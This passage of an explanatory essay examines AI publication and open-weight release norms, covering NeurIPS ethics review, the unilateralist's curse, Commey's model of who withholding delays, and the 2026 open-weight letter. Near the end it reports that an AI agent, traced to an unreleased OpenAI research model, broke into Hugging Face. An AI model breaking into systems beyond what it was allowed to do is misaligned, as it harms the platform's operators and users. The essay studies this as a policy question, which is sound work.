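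The current handbook from NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts. Authors must still consider possible harms, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper. Under the code of ethics that the conference adopted in 2023, they should release models at high risk of misuse with safeguards, such as conditions on access. If a reviewer flags a possible breach of the code, ethics reviewers comment on the paper. They cannot reject it, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS (2026) says in its call for ethics reviewers that such rejections are rare and that in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

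This arrangement avoids the bias that individual vetoes create, since no single ethics reviewer can block a paper. But it does little to stop a determined author, because NeurIPS lets authors post papers online before or during review. A dangerous method may therefore be public before an ethics reviewer sees it. Rejection would then deny the authors a prestigious publication, but the method would stay public.

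The conference also asks for enough information to reproduce the results, which may mean code, data or weights. The Partnership had foreseen that a conference might reject a paper because the team had withheld its training data as a precaution. However, NeurIPS lets authors explain why they are not submitting code or data.

### Openness, small groups and the comparison with other fields

The main objection to withholding research is that other people can't check it for errors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalls in *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* that many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI's strategy made its work harder to replicate and verify. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the strategy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute argued for openness by citing cryptographers, who publish their systems so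 that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses.

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) replies that researchers can choose what they release, when and to whom. Even before the dispute over GPT-2, few laboratories always published complete working systems. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) adds that a laboratory can explain what its system does and why it is withholding parts of it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. To check a result, however, outsiders also need access to the system, which OpenAI gave to a few outside groups in 2019.

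A second objection to selective access is that restrictions favour large organisations. Small groups have less time and money for reviews and are less likely to be on a list of trusted partners. Whittlestone and Ovadya share the concern that a few wealthy research groups and nations could gain too much control over AI. They think established institutions could reduce this danger by making decisions legitimate and preventing laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy. Crootof thinks that sharing with trusted partners at least reduces the advantage of large institutions, and the Partnership on AI suggests a quick review process for low-risk work.

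Whittlestone and Ovadya's reply depended on institutions that the AI field did not have. Two years later, the Partnership on AI was still only encouraging it to explore an advisory body like the American board that advises on dangerous biological research. The Partnership acknowledged that the board is a national body, while AI research is global. The board had also once recommended cuts to a study, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the authors would have made the cuts.

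Critics also doubt that biosecurity and computer security are good models. Specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk, but AI researchers often develop general methods with many possible uses. The EFF had already objected, in the case of GPT-2, that there was no manufacturer to warn. The Partnership on AI points out that realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human vision rather than in software.

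Whittlestone and Ovadya concede that the risks of general methods are hard to assess early, but think some lines of research are still recognisably dangerous. They also accept that another group may release a technology anyway, but argue that a delay can still give people time to build defences. This argument is persuasive only if somebody knows what is coming and can prepare for it. Crootof sees no need to invent every rule from scratch, because other fields have worked on the problem for decades. She warns that too much caution about irreversible releases would also stop useful research, so she wants researchers to agree on principles before they face a particular case and are tempted to favour their own interests.

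### Deployment and commercial secrecy

The Partnership on AI focused its white paper on publication but acknowledged there that AI often has no clear line between publishing research and deploying a product. In 2023 it turned to guidance for companies that deploy large models. This addressed a gap in the earlier recommendations, since a company can launch a product without submitting a paper.

Some companies have become more reluctant to publish papers, though not necessarily because of the risks. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about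 generative AI, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the transformer papers, in which Google researchers described the design that GPT-2 and its successors use.

According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), DeepMind slowed publication to keep a competitive advantage. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look bad and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding such results can make AI less safe, because users and other developers do not learn about the weaknesses.

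In 2019 Google had described a different kind of review, in a statement that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote. It said that it generally sought to share its research but first considered the risk of abuse, including how unusual the work was and what could reduce the harm. The two policies might delay the same paper, but for different reasons. A safety review would select papers by the harm they could do, and a delay would be useful mainly if the laboratory warned people who could prepare. An embargo based on strategic value can let a dangerous paper through if it has no commercial importance, and it ends when secrecy stops being profitable, whether or not anyone has built a defence.

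## Holding back a model when rivals may release one anyway

Delaying a model's release gives people time to prepare only until someone else releases a similar one. Brown University students argued in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 was futile because others could rebuild it. The general argument is that a laboratory loses its lead without protecting anyone if it holds back a model when a rival will publish anyway.

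Suppose that five laboratories can each release a model whose true value is V* = −1, and that one of them has wrongly concluded that release is worthwhile. If that laboratory holds back, there is still a 49.9% chance that at least one of the other four makes the same mistake. Its restraint therefore prevents release about half the time and otherwise delays it. With twenty rivals instead of four, the chance that at least one releases the model is 97%.

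These figures assume that the laboratories' errors are independent. If half the variance of each error is common to all five laboratories, because they build similar models and run similar tests, then when one laboratory wrongly favours release, there is about a 74% chance that at least one rival does too. Holding back then prevents release only about a quarter of the time. Correlated errors make bad releases rarer overall, but they also make it more likely that a rival will release what one laboratory holds back.

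Even so, a laboratory that cares only about the common good and thinks release would be harmful has no reason here to release its model. Doing so would turn a 50% or 74% chance of harm into a certainty. The argument for release needs a further premise, such as that the laboratory loses customers if a rival releases first, or that its own release would do some good that the rival's would not.

If five laboratories each release a model because another probably will, the model is certain to come out, even if all five think it dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore advise researchers to ignore the prospect that another group will publish and to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

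This advice is good where much of the field might follow the same rule, but weaker where one determined rival will not. Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to disregard the fact that similar work is already public. That is hard to defend for open-weight models, because no agreement can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Rivals with comparable models sometimes hold back too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a chosen group of technology and security companies, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would also restrict it to a small set of companies. OpenAI may have had its own reasons, so this does not prove that Anthropic's restraint led to OpenAI's.

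### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on who would use the time and for what. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. For defenders, they also ask whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. These criteria favour disclosing software flaws, because a company can often write a patch in weeks and send it to users automatically. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the system of locks.

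Shevlane and Dafoe thought the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits would often be hard to patch, as with the locks. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People identify one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they left out publication's other benefits, such as scientific progress.

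The dispute in 2026 has been largely about hacking. Defenders can patch software flaws, so the case for openness is stronger here than in the cases Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind. But while defenders can use a report of a flaw to repair it, a model that finds flaws can help attackers find ones that no defender has looked for.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the question of who gains into a mathematical model. Restriction delays only people who lack a substitute, meaning a comparable capability from another source, such as theft, a rival's release or independent development. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ a year, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release gives everybody access at once. If access is worth q units of capability to a group, release raises that group's expected capability at time t by

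ΔC = q × e^(−λt).

The table applies this formula to Commey's illustrative rates, on the assumption that access is equally useful to everyone (q = 1).

| Group | Substitutes found per year (λ) | Average wait for a substitute | Capability that release adds at one year | At two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries, such as states | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.25 |
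| Opportunistic misusers | Near zero | Very long | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Release helps sophisticated adversaries less than it helps defenders because the adversaries would more often have found a substitute anyway. Opportunists gain the most. They can use a technology but not develop it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". If a unit of capability did as much harm when held by either kind of attacker as it did good when held by defenders, release would add 1.39 units of harm and 0.50 units of protection at one year.

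Commey warns that whether release is better depends on more than the comparison between adversaries and defenders. It also depends on how much harm opportunists do, how widely defenders use the model, and how much it matters that a released model can't be recalled. The comparison itself can also reverse if the model is more useful to adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, so release helps adversaries more.

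Commey compares four policies: keeping the model restricted, giving it to selected defenders before releasing it publicly, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. Under the baseline assumptions, giving defenders early access ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, and continued restriction ranks third. Continued restriction is best in 18% of 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, but that share varies from 8% to 32% depending on the ranges Commey allows. Commey chose the inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the results show which quantities matter but not which policy a laboratory should choose.

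An early start for defenders works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey's baseline assumes that defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. Under that assumption, they have about a 50% chance of finishing in time with a four-month start and a 63% chance with a seven-month start.

A head start of that length is close to the lead that closed models now have over open-weight ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that on hacking tests, leading open-weight models in 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

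This gap is only a rough guide to how long withholding delays an attacker. Criminals may steal a closed model sooner, or lack the equipment to run an open one. Commey notes that Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. And most defenders cannot use a patch until somebody has checked and distributed it.

Withholding a research result may gain even less time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that it came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic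 reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October. Anthropic therefore already had that algorithm when OpenAI released its proof, and keeping the result from the public would have required both companies to hold back.

### The open-weight letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute over open weights escalated in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model performed nearly as well as the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported.

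Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Nvidia, Meta and Amazon signed it, and Google and OpenAI joined after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also think it is dangerous to rely on a few closed models, which outsiders cannot properly inspect and which may fail or be vulnerable to attack.

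On 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from doing so. But he thought open models could be riskier than closed ones, because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

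Amodei also doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily available materials, whereas a defence would take years. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said the testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

Such tests would give developers an institution to defer to, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. No such institution existed when Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed in *Beyond the Binary* that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to open, which is a unilateralist situation.

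An incident that same month supported the signatories' point about defenders. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, by then a leading platform for sharing models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked material that contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. The incident shows that a defender with access to a closed model may still be unable to use it to analyse an attack, though Commey notes that one case does not show how often this happens.

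AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) made a broader case for openness a year earlier. OpenAI had just released an open-weight model weaker than its closed GPT-5, and Meta was suggesting it might keep its strongest future models closed. The essay argued that if the best models are always closed, everybody must rent an essential technology from a few companies. It also said the best models offered attackers only negligible advantages. The Hugging Face attack makes that second claim hard to defend for hacking, but the concern about dependence remains.

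### Commercial and national interests

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies from competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies but said this had never been his goal.

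Supporters of open release have interests too. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models, because none of them is then strong enough to design its own chips. Academics need open models for their research, and Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, says he does too. Commey adds that a company may publish weights to undercut a competitor's product while other people are harmed by misuse.

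Interests on both sides weaken the remedies for the curse, though they do not show that either side is wrong. Averaging estimates works when they are as likely to be too high as too low. If most of the companies consulted profit from cheap models, their average will be too favourable to release, and adding more such companies will not correct it. The letter of 24 July resembles a majority vote, but companies with a stake in the outcome chose whether to sign, and the people a misused model would harm had no vote.

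National interests make agreement even harder. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it publishes the weights. The letter argues for openness as a way to extend American leadership. Chinese developers have no reason to share either aim. In the model of the curse, everyone is estimating the same V*, so sharing evidence brings their estimates together, but governments that want different outcomes can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about a release.

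### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the weights, it removed hacking-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

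Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that an open model from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% and the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3%.

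An attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model, which solved 85.7% of the tasks, gained little hacking ability from Moonshot's cut version, which solved 81%. The uncut version would have been the strongest of the open models that Moonshot compared. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, the first release causes all the harm, but each open-weight release adds harm to the extent that it improves on the models already public.

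Moonshot's rule would pass Shevlane and Dafoe's test if "absolute frontier" meant the strongest open model. If every developer refused to publish a model better at hacking than that one, the hacking ability of open models would stop rising. But the phrase may also include closed models, and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is behind the best of those. On that reading, open models could keep improving as long as they stayed behind closed ones. Kimi K3 had already raised the level of open models in July, when it outperformed GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, in tests by the American standards agency NIST.

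Concern about misuse was probably not Moonshot's only reason. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that search for security flaws, AsiaOne reported. If Moonshot was adapting to rules it expected, its decision is better evidence of government influence than of voluntary restraint.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

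Closed laboratories also have to decide whether to offer their strongest models to customers at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones.

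A company may hold back a model for reasons other than restraint. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger system called Model 2, but it also told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). OpenAI showed clearer restraint with Astra, slowing its release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. By September, OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that both companies were then preparing to go public, so they had to reassure investors as well as governments.

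An employee normally has no authority to release a model or block it, so the employees' disagreement with their executives is not itself a unilateralist situation. The outcome depends on the executives' estimate, which need not be the most optimistic. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. A company could reduce this danger by polling its staff. Bostrom and colleagues worried that consulting people about a secret might reveal it, but these employees already know about the models. The employees' errors may be correlated, though, because they work with the same evidence and many have a financial interest in the company.

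In the curse's model, an agent who holds back leaves the world as it was, but this isn't true of a developer that withholds an AI model and keeps using it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Commey cites an OpenAI investigation, which found that a research model the company had never released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.
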